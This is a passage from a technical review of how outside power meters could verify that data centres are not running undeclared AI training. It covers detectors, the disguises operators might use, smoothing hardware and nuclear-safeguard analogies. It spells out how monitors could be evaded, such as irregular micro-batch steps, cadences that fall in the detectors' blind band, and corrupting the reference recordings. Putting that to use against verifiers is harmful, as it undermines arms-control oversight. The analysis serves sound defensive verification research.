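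A longer run also gives the verifier more recordings to check. This helps most when a detector's misses are random, because even a modest detection rate then produces many flags over several weeks. Another month of recordings adds little if the disguise works for the same reason every time.

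## Can a meter at the rack or facility input detect a large training run?

In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the power entering a rack or building should rise and fall at the same rate. Kimpson and colleagues published a detector for this rhythm in October 2026. All their power recordings are simulated because they had no multi-GPU facility with an outside meter, so the detection rates below still need to be checked in a real data centre.

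In the simulated facility, one main job takes 90% of the power for AI work. Eight small permitted jobs, half of them training and half fine-tuning, share the rest. The main job is inference if the operator is honest and training if the operator is cheating. The verifier has to determine which it is from a five-minute recording. The small jobs produce weak rhythms in the power draw in both cases, so detecting a faint rhythm does not show that the main job is training.

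### Following a rhythm that wanders

One test is to compute the spectrum of the whole recording and look for a tall, narrow peak. This works when the steps repeat at a constant rate, but in real runs the rate drifts, which spreads the peak over many frequencies. A test of this kind detected 98% of simulated training runs when the rate was steady, 59% when it drifted by about 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which needs the rhythm to stay in phase throughout the recording, never detected more than 3%.

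Kimpson and colleagues instead used Viterbi tracking, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow faint tones that change pitch. They cut each recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computed each frame's spectrum in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A frame is long enough for a 0.9 Hz rhythm to complete about 14 cycles and show up as a peak, and short enough that the rhythm's frequency usually changes little within it.

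Let $S_{kj}$ be the strength of the fluctuations in frequency bin $k$ during frame $j$, and $\tilde S_j$ the median strength over all 23 bins in that frame. The contrast of a bin is

$$L_{kj} = \ln S_{kj} - \ln \tilde S_j.$$

A bin at the median strength has a contrast of 0, and a bin at 20 times the median has a contrast of about 3. Comparing each bin with others in the same frame prevents a general rise in power from being mistaken for a rhythm.

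The detector then looks for a path through the frames, one bin per frame, that stays on strong bins without jumping around. The score of a recording with $N$ frames is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_0,\ldots,k_{N-1}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} L_{k_j j} - \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

Here $k_j$ is the bin that the path occupies in frame $j$. The left-hand sum is the total contrast along the path, and the right-hand sum is the total number of bins the path moves between frames. Kimpson and colleagues set $\lambda$, the penalty for each bin moved, to 1, so a path should change bin only if doing so gains more than one unit of contrast over the following frames. Dividing by $N$ makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

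With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about $10^{49}$ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons by keeping only the best path to each bin at each frame.

Even a recording of pure inference has a best path, because random peaks occasionally line up. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was about 0.91. At that threshold, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest wander tested. A theoretical test given the average spectra of training and inference detected every run, so a better detector could catch the few that the tracker missed.

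The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate because it depends on how power draw fluctuates during inference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one large, noisy inference service. A real service runs on many servers that work independently, so their fluctuations would partly cancel and the total would be smoother. This could cause more false alarms, because the score measures how far a rhythm stands out from the background, not how many megawatts it involves. A small permitted fine-tuning job might then score as highly as a large forbidden run. A verifier would have to set the threshold from recordings of the facility made when it was known to be doing only permitted work.

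### The minimum meter

The meter can be quite slow. At the cadences Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the tracker kept its full detection rate if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Taking one reading a second cut the detection rate to 33%, as did averaging each reading over a full second, even at 20 readings a second.

The minimum of two readings a second relies on aliasing, because the tracker detects cadences above 1 Hz by the false, slower rhythm they produce in the readings. A meter with a sharp anti-alias filter would remove those cadences, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

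Power equipment between the chips and the meter can also suppress some frequencies. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed half the swing near the cadence, the detection rate barely changed. Removing 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz cut the detection rate to 45–63%.

A data centre's existing power readings may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a large site where the sensors in the racks' power supplies average over one second, and the monitoring system stores a value only every few seconds. These readings also overestimate the racks' power. Grid companies have faster instruments. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes recorders at the substations of Dominion Energy, an American utility, that report 60 times a second. A verifier could therefore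 use an existing type of meter, but would probably have to install its own.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues next simulated an operator that knows how the detector works and reshapes its main training run to avoid it. They tested 46 settings across eight disguises. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings.

| Disguise | Effect on the power trace | Most it hid from the tracker | Extra time per trained token |
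|---|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between steps | Pauses come at irregular intervals | 24% | 159% |
| Drifting cadence | Rhythm moves slowly up and down in frequency | 3% | 356% at one setting |
| Varying the work per step | Some steps last much longer than others | 55% | about 0% |
| Slipping step boundaries | Pauses shift away from their regular times | 0% | not measured |
| Moving the cadence | Rhythm sits near the edge of the search band | 0% | not measured |
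| Softening the transitions | Power rises and falls more gradually | 0% | not measured |
| Filling the pauses | Power drops less while chips wait | 0% | not measured separately |
| Adding other jobs | The run makes up less of the total load | 0% | not measured |

The hidden shares are for five-minute recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the increases in training time come from a single A100. Random idle time is a poor way for the operator to hide training, since it makes the run about 2.6 times as long (a 159% increase) and still leaves three quarters of recordings detectable.

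Two of the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the load, they gave that share to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the recording still contained plenty of training. In a separate test, a set of classifiers caught every run when unrelated work took up half the load, but that does not show whether they would do so when inference takes up 80%.

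The zero for filled pauses is odd, because completely filling the pauses should leave nothing to detect. The small jobs may explain it, since they kept their own rhythms, which would stand out once the main run's power draw became flat. If so, the tracker was flagging the facility for its permitted work and might have missed a site without such jobs.

Varying the amount of work in each step was the only disguise that hid a large share of recordings from the tracker. In training, chips often process several small batches, called micro-batches, before each weight update. The operator can change how many they process from one step to the next, so the pauses no longer come at regular intervals. The chips never sit idle, so the run doesn't slow down. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a version that kept the average number of micro-batches per step unchanged, and it hid 73% of recordings.

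A somewhat better detector adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of scoring only the best one. On new simulated recordings, it raised the detection rate for the more effective version from 28% to 36%, so it still missed most of them.

### What irregular steps cost in learning

A disguised run that keeps its speed can still learn less from the same data. An update based on more examples is more accurate, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard approximation, in which a step on a batch of size $B$ makes a fraction

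$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress that a perfectly accurate update would make. The quantity $B_{\text{noise}}$, the gradient noise scale, measures how much individual examples disagree about the right update. In their test model it was about 14 micro-batches, and ordinary steps used 8. An ordinary step therefore makes 36% of the maximum progress, and a step with 64 micro-batches makes 82%. The larger step uses eight times the data for 2.3 times the progress.

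The version of the disguise that hid 55% of recordings uses these oversized steps about one time in ten, so the average step is three times as large and the run makes a third as many updates from the same data. To measure the lost efficiency directly, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens of text, with and without the disguise. The disguised run needed 267% more data to reach the same result, rather than the 163% predicted by the formula.

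Training with the version of the disguise that hid 73% of recordings took 93% more data than undisguised training. With training settings tuned separately for each, it still took 81% more. On the same chips, needing 93% more data would extend a three-month run to almost six months.

This is the most important figure in the study for an operator deciding whether to cheat, and it may not hold for large runs. By the same formula, keeping the average step size unchanged should cause an efficiency loss of only about 25% in this model, so most of the measured loss has some other cause. If that cause is specific to small models or to the training recipe, a skilled operator might avoid it. The formula also implies that the efficiency loss approaches zero when ordinary batches are much smaller than the noise scale, because progress is then almost proportional to batch size and large steps waste little.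 Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the efficiency loss is similar in the largest training runs.

### Combining evidence over a day

A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so the verifier can collect more than five minutes of data before deciding. It can't rely on a single flag, because even an honest facility would produce about three a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the scores from successive five-minute windows. They first compare each score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from an honest facility. Let $p$ be the share of honest windows that score at least as high. They convert this into

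$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiply the values of $e$ from all the windows so far. The alarm sounds if the product exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than 99% of honest ones has $p = 0.01$ and multiplies the total by 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough. A typical honest window, with $p = 0.5$, multiplies it by about 0.7.

This works like a fair bet against the operator's honesty. If the facility is honest, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and $e$ averages exactly 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. The verifier can therefore watch indefinitely without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%, if the windows are independent. In a simulated day at 2,000 honest facilities, the test raised three false alarms, in line with that limit. At a real facility, an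 unusual background load might last for weeks and make the false alarms cluster.

Within an hour, the method flagged 68% of the runs disguised with oversized steps, and within six hours it flagged all of them. It flagged 44% of the runs with the more effective disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

More time would not catch most of the 26 runs that escaped. For 25 of them, the product did not tend to grow, because their windows looked too much like honest ones. Detection also depended heavily on the cadence. The tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows in a middle range that covered about two fifths of the cadences tested.

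The 87% detection rate is an average over cadences chosen at random, but the operator in this scenario knows the detector and could choose its cadence deliberately. About 80 of the 200 simulated runs fell in the difficult range. If nearly all of the 26 runs that escaped detection were among those 80, an operator that chose a cadence in that range would escape about one time in three.

### Does real data-centre power look like the simulation?

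Few outsiders have seen enough real power traces to answer this question. Attendees at a webinar described data-centre waveforms as "very hard to come by", according to a record published by NASPI (2026), a group that works on synchronised grid instruments. Ko and Zhu, whose training model Kimpson and colleagues adopted, also had no public measurements from the newest data centres.

The best public evidence comes from Dominion Energy in Virginia. Mishra and colleagues studied about a year of records from the substation of a 100-megawatt data centre, starting when it was connected in June 2024. The data centre's power draw swung by 10–15 megawatts during the period they examined most closely, and the swings were visible on a transmission line that also served other substations.

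The rhythm changed over the year. In the first months it repeated at 0.7 Hz, and nearly a year later a 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared. The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, and its frequency varied continuously in December 2024 but stayed constant in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days. These changes support using a detector that can track shifts in frequency. However, Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the data centre was running, so the records do not show that a meter correctly identified training.

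The records also suggest that the search band is too narrow, since 0.2 Hz lies below its lower edge of 0.3 Hz. Harmonics might rescue the tracker in such cases. A rhythm that is not a smooth wave also contains weaker waves at two, three or more times its frequency. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the size of the $h$-th harmonic of a load that switches between two levels as proportional to

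$$\frac{|\sin(h\pi D)|}{h},$$

where $D$ is the share of each cycle spent at high power. If $D$ is 0.7, a 0.2 Hz rhythm has a harmonic at 0.4 Hz that is 59% as large, and this falls inside the band.

Much slower rhythms would be harder to detect. Krajacic and colleagues cite training swings as slow as 0.05 Hz, and *EasyRider* used an industrial power trace whose largest dips are about 22 seconds apart. A 16-second frame contains less than one of these cycles, and the tracker's frequency bins are too wide to separate the harmonics. A frame with ten cycles would last nearly four minutes, so the verifier would have to analyse hours of data instead of five-minute recordings.

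Kimpson and colleagues argue that slowing the step rate below the band makes learning less efficient, because it requires larger batches. But steps also take longer when the same batch runs on fewer chips or the model is larger, so some runs are probably below the band already, even though their operators aren't trying to evade detection.

### Innocent loads with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating pattern in the power, which things other than training can also cause. To see whether more sophisticated analysis could tell the difference, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers more information about each recording, such as the shape of its cycles. They then tested the classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, including a scientific program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, and a chip's own power controller. Every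 classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

This was inevitable for one of the five, a decoy that ran complete training steps and then discarded the updates, because the simulation gave it exactly the same power trace as training. The others are a more practical problem because an honest operator might run them. Servers that only handle prefill could also produce a regular cycle when busy.

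A card's power controller, for example, can produce an unintended rhythm. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation from the card's power management at 0.31–0.45 Hz, which is inside the search band. It appeared whenever the workload varied over time. It should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers of different cards are not synchronised. On 10,000 cards, their combined fluctuation would be about 100 times that of one card, while a synchronised training rhythm would be 10,000 times as large as on one card.

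Other equipment can oscillate. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation in Dominion's grid that lasted about two hours. The data centre's owner confirmed that its backup power supplies had caused the oscillation. That frequency is far above the search band, so the tracker would not pick it up.

A verifier could list each facility's harmless rhythms and disregard them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. Finding the source of each rhythm would require access to the facility. An operator that knew the list could also hide a training run by moving its cadence to a listed frequency. A detection is therefore better treated as grounds for an inspection than as proof of a violation.

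If an agreement allows small training runs, the tracker will detect those too, and its score does not show how large a run is.

### Smoothing that protects the grid

Data-centre operators have their own reasons to smooth out regular power swings. The swings can make generators and transmission lines oscillate, and grid companies have begun to limit them. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the American utility Southern Company allows a facility to fluctuate by at most 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and by 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. Fuller's slides for the company explain that slower fluctuations can make whole regions of the grid oscillate, while faster ones can twist generator shafts. Rashwan and Meridji (2026), in *Large Load Performance Requirements*, recommend that grid operators address power cycling when they connect large new loads, so such limits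 will probably spread.

A training run could meet a limit like this and still be detectable. Suppose a run draws 100 megawatts and its power falls by 30% for the last three tenths of each step. By Krajacic and colleagues' formula, this produces a wave of about 15 megawatts at the step cadence, and the operator would have to remove about a third of it. In simulation, the tracker worked almost as well with half the swing removed. A 30-megawatt run with the same pattern would comply without any smoothing.

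The tools that operators install can do more than the minimum. They fall into three groups, with different consequences for a verifier.

**Extra work on the chip.** Software can fill each pause in training with throwaway calculations. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a version that can make a GB200 chip draw nearly 800 watts and stops when the training job needs the chip. On a cluster spanning a whole data-centre region, it "completely mitigated" the training pulses and slowed the work by less than 3%. An operator can turn it on with a single setting. If that result relies on the site's usual one-second power readings, a small 1 Hz ripple could have gone undetected. Even if the smoothing is imperfect, it slows training far less than the disguises that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

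The main drawback is higher electricity use. Choukse and colleagues simulated a related GB200 feature that keeps a chip's power above a chosen minimum. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, a training run used 10.5% more energy. The feature is also less thorough than software. Its highest setting still allows swings of about 20% of rated power, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating. It also wears out with use, and Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years.

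**Energy storage.** Capacitors or batteries that absorb the swings in power draw waste little energy and do not slow training. NVIDIA tested its new power supplies, which contain capacitors, while a language model was training. Peak demand from the grid fell by 30%, and the variations in the rack's input power largely disappeared.

How much storage a run needs depends on the size and length of its swings. If power rises by $\Delta P$ for a share $D$ of each step, and a step lasts $T$ seconds, a perfectly flat input requires

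$$E = \Delta P \, D(1-D)\,T.$$

Flattening the 300-watt swing from the earlier GB300 example, which occupies two thirds of a one-second step, takes about 67 joules per GPU. An 800-watt swing with the same timing would take 178 joules, and at 0.2 Hz, the frequency Dominion recorded most often, even the 300-watt swing would take 333 joules. NVIDIA's capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, so they would flatten quick, shallow swings but leave much of the slow or deep ones for a meter to detect. *EasyRider* similarly states that these capacitors handle only brief changes, of up to 60 milliseconds, which is roughly how long 65 joules can power a GPU drawing 1,100 watts.

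Batteries remove that limitation. The *EasyRider* prototype, a 10-kilowatt unit that combines a battery with electrical filters, spread a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. A meter upstream of such a unit would therefore not record the training run's cadence.

**Staggered jobs.** If several training jobs have similar rhythms, an operator can smooth their total power draw by starting them a few seconds apart, so that some draw less while others draw more. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes software that chooses the starting times. The delay is trivial for a job that lasts hours. However, staggering can't smooth a single large run that uses the whole facility, and jobs whose rhythms differ or change would not stay staggered.

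### Can the verifier move the meter?

To deal with energy storage, Kimpson and colleagues propose moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the store and the chips or on the store itself. This is fairly easy with a battery that serves a whole site. *EasyRider* notes that such a battery leaves the swings in all the wiring between it and the racks, so there are many places to measure them. If each rack has its own storage unit, a meter could go on the connection between the unit and the rack. It is still hard to place a meter between the chips and capacitors inside a rack's power shelf, as in the GB300. Detecting staggered jobs takes more meters, since separate readings for each group of racks would show rhythms that cancel in the total.

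If the chip runs throwaway calculations to smooth its power draw, the draw is nearly flat, and no meter outside the chip, wherever it is placed, can recover the slow rhythm of training. A fast probe on the card's supply cable might still distinguish these calculations from training, but the single-card experiments did not include this kind of smoothing.

An agreement could require a facility that declares only inference to keep smoothing software off or explain why it needs it. Such a facility has little reason to run the software, because inference servers do not normally pause together. The verifier might notice a breach, because an ordinary chatbot service draws less power when it has fewer users, while a smoothed training run stays close to full power day and night. The tracker does not check for this difference, and treats a flat recording as evidence that no training is taking place.

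## Can a meter confirm that chips run only the declared work?

All the detectors described so far look for signs of training, so an operator can evade them by hiding those signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, proposes instead that the verifier record signals from the permitted workloads and later flag any signal unlike them. This method needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson, who calls it a signature check, published a test of it in November 2026 and found no earlier test that used measurements from outside the chip.

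Scher and Thiergart proposed this because they doubted that a classifier built in one country would work on another country's chips. The operator may use different models, software or even its own chip designs, and it can run any code it likes. In their example, a classifier relies on training keeping chips 40% busy and inference 20%. An operator could halve the speed of its training to match inference, and a determined state might accept the delay. With a signature check, hidden training has to resemble one particular job, such as a specific 70-billion-weight model running in an 8-bit format on 128 H100s.

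To make the recordings, the operator runs its usual permitted work while an inspector reviews the code and a meter measures the chips. The inspector then gives up access to the code and relies on the meter. If the signal changes, or the operator introduces a new kind of workload, the inspector reviews the code again. The recordings need not expose sensitive inputs, because a model should draw power in much the same way whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. The code and weights are still sensitive, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with home. They thought the method could be ready in under two years, but did not know how much a workload's signature would vary or how finely a verifier would have to define each workload.

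Baker and colleagues prefer to record the permitted work on the verifier's own hardware so that the operator can't interfere with the recordings. But the recordings then have to match what the operator's chips produce. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power signature as an unsolved research problem.

### How an isolation forest scores a recording

Kimpson's check describes each five-second recording by 25 features and uses an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees, to measure how unusual the recording is. To grow a tree, a program takes a random sample of the declared recordings, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the groups in the same way until each recording is alone or the tree reaches its size limit.

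A recording that resembles many others takes many cuts to separate from them, while an unusual one takes few. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example by the method's inventors in which a normal point took 12 cuts and an anomaly took 4. The score of a recording $x$ is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts over all the trees and $c$ is the number expected for a typical point in a random sample. Kimpson grew 500 trees with the software's default of 256 recordings each, for which $c$ is about 10.2. A recording that takes 10.2 cuts therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer scores higher. His alarm threshold of 0.629 corresponds to just under 7 cuts.

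The forest is fitted only to declared work, but its features still reflect some knowledge of training workloads. Kimpson adapted them from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen theirs to separate training from inference. The features may be less sensitive to other kinds of undeclared work.

### The experiment on one H200

Kimpson made 62 recordings, totalling 23.4 hours, with the same H200, current probe and 168-million-weight language model as in his tests of the classifiers. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He trained the forest on 680 five-second windows of this work, a little under an hour. He then took another 340 windows from a different day, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold at the score that 95% of them fell below.

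He then tried five ways to disguise training. Time-sharing alternated training and inference on the card, while co-location ran them side by side as separate programs. Jitter and padding altered the training run's timing, and the fifth method lowered the card's power limit. The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other four disguises, although it had not learned from any of them. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

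A real verifier would watch continuously, so Kimpson also ran the check as a monitor that scored a new window every second. It raised an alarm when the scores of three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, he had hidden 188 complete episodes of training within inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. Stricter and looser alarm rules also caught every episode.

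In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the card was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, but so short a test can't rule out a high false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of $F$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is

$$e^{-0.475F},$$

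which is still 5% when $F$ is 6.3. The true rate could therefore be as high as six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill at all, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chatbot server is essentially unknown. A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same card also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the same 28 minutes.

The test day covers only time-sharing. The results for the other four disguises come from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. He made just one run for each of three mixtures of co-located training and inference.

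### How close does hidden training come to permitted work?

Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68. Hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The only declared windows in that higher range were the first ones of each decode run, probably because a program behaves differently while it starts up.

The hidden run that came closest to permitted work was the co-located one in which neither program paused for the other. Its lowest score was 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629, a difference of about two thirds of a cut in the forest. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on only two recordings. When Kimpson resampled them, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, and the highest value would reduce the margin to 0.017.

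An operator that could measure its own score might adjust its training until the score fell below the threshold, and with a margin this small, a minor change might be enough. Kimpson tested neither such an operator nor diluted LoRA.

The margin would matter less if permitted work always produced the same signal. The decode signal was very stable, and the check flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows over five days. The idle signal was less stable, and the check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day that set the threshold and 0.1% the day before.

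A reference made on a single day worked much worse. Kimpson built one from ten windows spread over four minutes of a decode run, and repeated this for three runs on different days. On average, a reference flagged 29% of decode windows from the other days. This was partly because it used so little data, since it also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from its own run. But the higher rate on other days suggests that a verifier should record each workload in several sessions.

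### What happens when the reference is wrong?

The check depends on two sets of recordings made on the operator's own chips, one to fit the forest to declared work and the other to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either set omits a workload or contains AI training.

| Error in the recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
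| None | All co-located windows flagged | One alarm in 8.8 hours | No error to notice |
| Only decode in both sets | All co-located windows flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Forest learned only decode, but idle helped set the threshold | No co-located windows flagged, all 188 episodes missed | No alarms on decode or idle | No |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Closest co-located run missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged | No |
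| Training makes up 7% of what the forest learned | Full fine-tuning missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged | No |

Omitting a workload from both sets is the least dangerous error. The forest had no examples of that workload, so it scores the work as unusual and raises an alarm whenever the workload runs. When Kimpson left prefill out, for example, the check flagged every prefill window. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would soon find the cause.

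The error is hidden if recordings of the missing workload are used to set the threshold. A forest that had learned only decode gave idle windows very high scores. Half the threshold recordings were idle, so the threshold rose to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. This could happen without cheating if an inspector forgot to include idle in one of the sets. The higher threshold also let prefill through. The forest had not learned prefill either, so under a normal threshold prefill would have set off alarms and revealed the problem.

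An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training while the verifier records. The threshold is the score that 95% of the recordings fall below, so it reaches the scores of training once training makes up about 5% of them. With $k$ windows of training added to the 340 honest ones, this happens when

$$\frac{k}{340+k} \geq 0.05,$$

or at 18 windows. That is 90 seconds of training in half an hour. Setting the threshold to flag fewer honest windows makes the check easier to corrupt. If the verifier sets it so that only 1% of the recordings exceed it, four windows are enough, and at 10% it takes 38.

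If the recordings that the forest learns from include training, the forest treats training as normal. About four minutes of training in an hour of recordings was enough to hide a later full fine-tuning run, but the check still flagged all LoRA training. It completely missed the closest co-located run only when training made up about 60% of the recordings.

### Protecting and testing the reference

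Kimpson's main recommendation is that the verifier should witness the recordings and make sure no training can happen during them. He could rely on his own recordings because he controlled the card. An inspector at a foreign data centre has a harder task. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it could be difficult to be sure the code on the screen is the code running on the chips.

The verifier could also screen the recordings with a classifier trained elsewhere. Kimpson considered using the hardened forest, but it misclassifies his prefill as training, so it would reject honest recordings as well as corrupt ones.

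After making the reference, the verifier should test the monitor on both permitted and forbidden work. Held-out recordings of declared workloads would show whether the reference is missing anything, unless a raised threshold hides the gap. To check whether the threshold is too high, the verifier can run known training and see whether the monitor flags it, which Kimpson calls a positive control. The working monitor flagged all undisguised training, while the one whose forest had learned only decode and whose threshold included idle flagged just 0.17%, an error that a single test run would have exposed.

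If an operator has corrupted the reference subtly, undisguised training is too easy a test to reveal it. With 18 windows of training in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training but missed the closest co-located run entirely. Test runs therefore have to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would.

The verifier can build the check without examples of disguised training but needs them to test it, which makes the method somewhat less appealing. If an operator invents a disguise closer to permitted work than any of the test runs, the verifier will not know whether the monitor can detect it. An agreement would also need to require the operator to let the verifier run training on the monitored chips.

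### What does an alarm mean?

An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, although no training was taking place. Hidden training and non-AI programs score in the same range, so the score doesn't help distinguish them. The check also flagged a run that carried out every training step and then discarded the updates, so even an alarm caused by training computations doesn't show that anyone trained a model.

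Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, defines an anomaly in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) as an "unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of monitored equipment. The definition also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. Inspectors first ask for an explanation, then follow up on whatever remains unresolved. The causes are normally innocent, according to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a report from a technical-assistance programme.

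The IAEA's list of possible anomalies includes unreported changes to how a facility operates, denial of access, and failure to meet an inspection goal for any reason. An AI agreement could similarly treat undeclared software updates and refusals to let inspectors make new recordings as anomalies, even without evidence of training.

Investigating an alarm may be harder with AI chips than with nuclear material. Inspectors can often remeasure uranium after a discrepancy, but a computation is over by the time they arrive, so they would have to rely on logs, saved copies of models and the operator's account. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors review the relevant code, which could show that the operator broke the rules or that the check needs new recordings. They don't specify how much access inspectors should get after an alarm, or how often they could use it. If false alarms forced inspectors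 to review code several times a day, access would no longer be temporary, and the operator would lose much of the privacy the method is meant to protect.

### The authentic warhead problem

Nuclear arms control offers another comparison. Past US-Russian treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026, counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carried them. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, expect future treaties to limit the total number of warheads, which would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

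One way to verify nuclear warheads is to use a template. Inspectors record the radiation, usually gamma rays, from a warhead they believe is real and compare later warheads with that recording. In their talk *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser call proving that the reference warhead is authentic the most fundamental challenge. If the state supplies a fake, the test will reject real warheads and accept other fakes. An AI verifier faces the same problem if an operator trains a model during the reference recording.

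Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles. A state is unlikely to fill its missiles with fakes, because its deterrent depends on real warheads. A verifier could similarly choose chips and times at random from a working chatbot service, and might gain some assurance because the operator has real customers to serve. That assurance is weaker than for a warhead, because an operator can run training alongside real inference or switch programs within seconds.

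The alternative to a template is to check for general attributes, such as whether an object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. Classifiers that look for signs of training are closer to attribute checks. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to inspecting many items of the same type. Attribute checks work better when the items differ but share some features. By the same reasoning, a signature check should work best on a large group of chips all running the same model.

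### Could a commercial service declare everything it runs?

Kimpson's declaration covered one model on one card. He did not test how the reference would grow for an operator with many models and varying demand, or whether a reference from one card works on another of the same type.

Scher and Thiergart expect a few workloads to occupy most chips, mainly the best models and those with the best performance for their price. *SUN* (2026) offers some support for this with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. One Llama model there handled about a billion tokens a day, and two fine-tuned variants handled about 100 million each. If the variants use the same design and software as the original, they should draw power in much the same way, so one set of recordings might cover all three.

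The less popular models are harder to cover. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses three weeks of requests to 89 models at the Chinese company Alibaba. Many such models sit unused for long periods but must respond quickly when a request arrives. To save chips, operators run several models on one GPU and load each model's weights when a customer needs it. *WarmServe* (2025) describes systems that keep several models on the same GPUs and divide the computing power among them by demand.

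Recording each model separately would be manageable. Kimpson's decode and prefill runs lasted about 14 minutes each. At that length, recording both phases of 89 models on three different days would take about 126 hours on one card, or a few hours spread over 40 cards. Recording combinations of models would take much longer. There are 3,916 possible pairs among 89 models, and recording each pair once for 14 minutes would take 39 days on one card. The verifier would also need recordings of models loading, and of each model under light and heavy demand. New models and software updates would require further recordings.

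A larger reference may also make cheating easier. Each additional workload widens the range of signals that the verifier accepts, and in Kimpson's experiment hidden training was already close to the edge of that range with one model. Two permitted models sharing a card might produce a signal similar to that of one model sharing it with training, though nobody has tested this.

The operator may also want to declare some training. MIRI's draft treaty would allow small fine-tuning runs, and a company that customises models for its customers might do them on the same cards that serve the models. If the reference includes fine-tuning, the forest learns to classify it as normal, as it did when Kimpson corrupted the recordings by adding training. The check could then no longer detect a larger or undeclared run of the same kind. A cloud company that rents out chips for any purpose may be unable to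 declare every workload in advance.

An operator could avoid some of these problems by running its most popular models on their own chips and everything else on a separate group. The signature check would cover only the chips with a narrow declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose combining methods this way, with the operator showing that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

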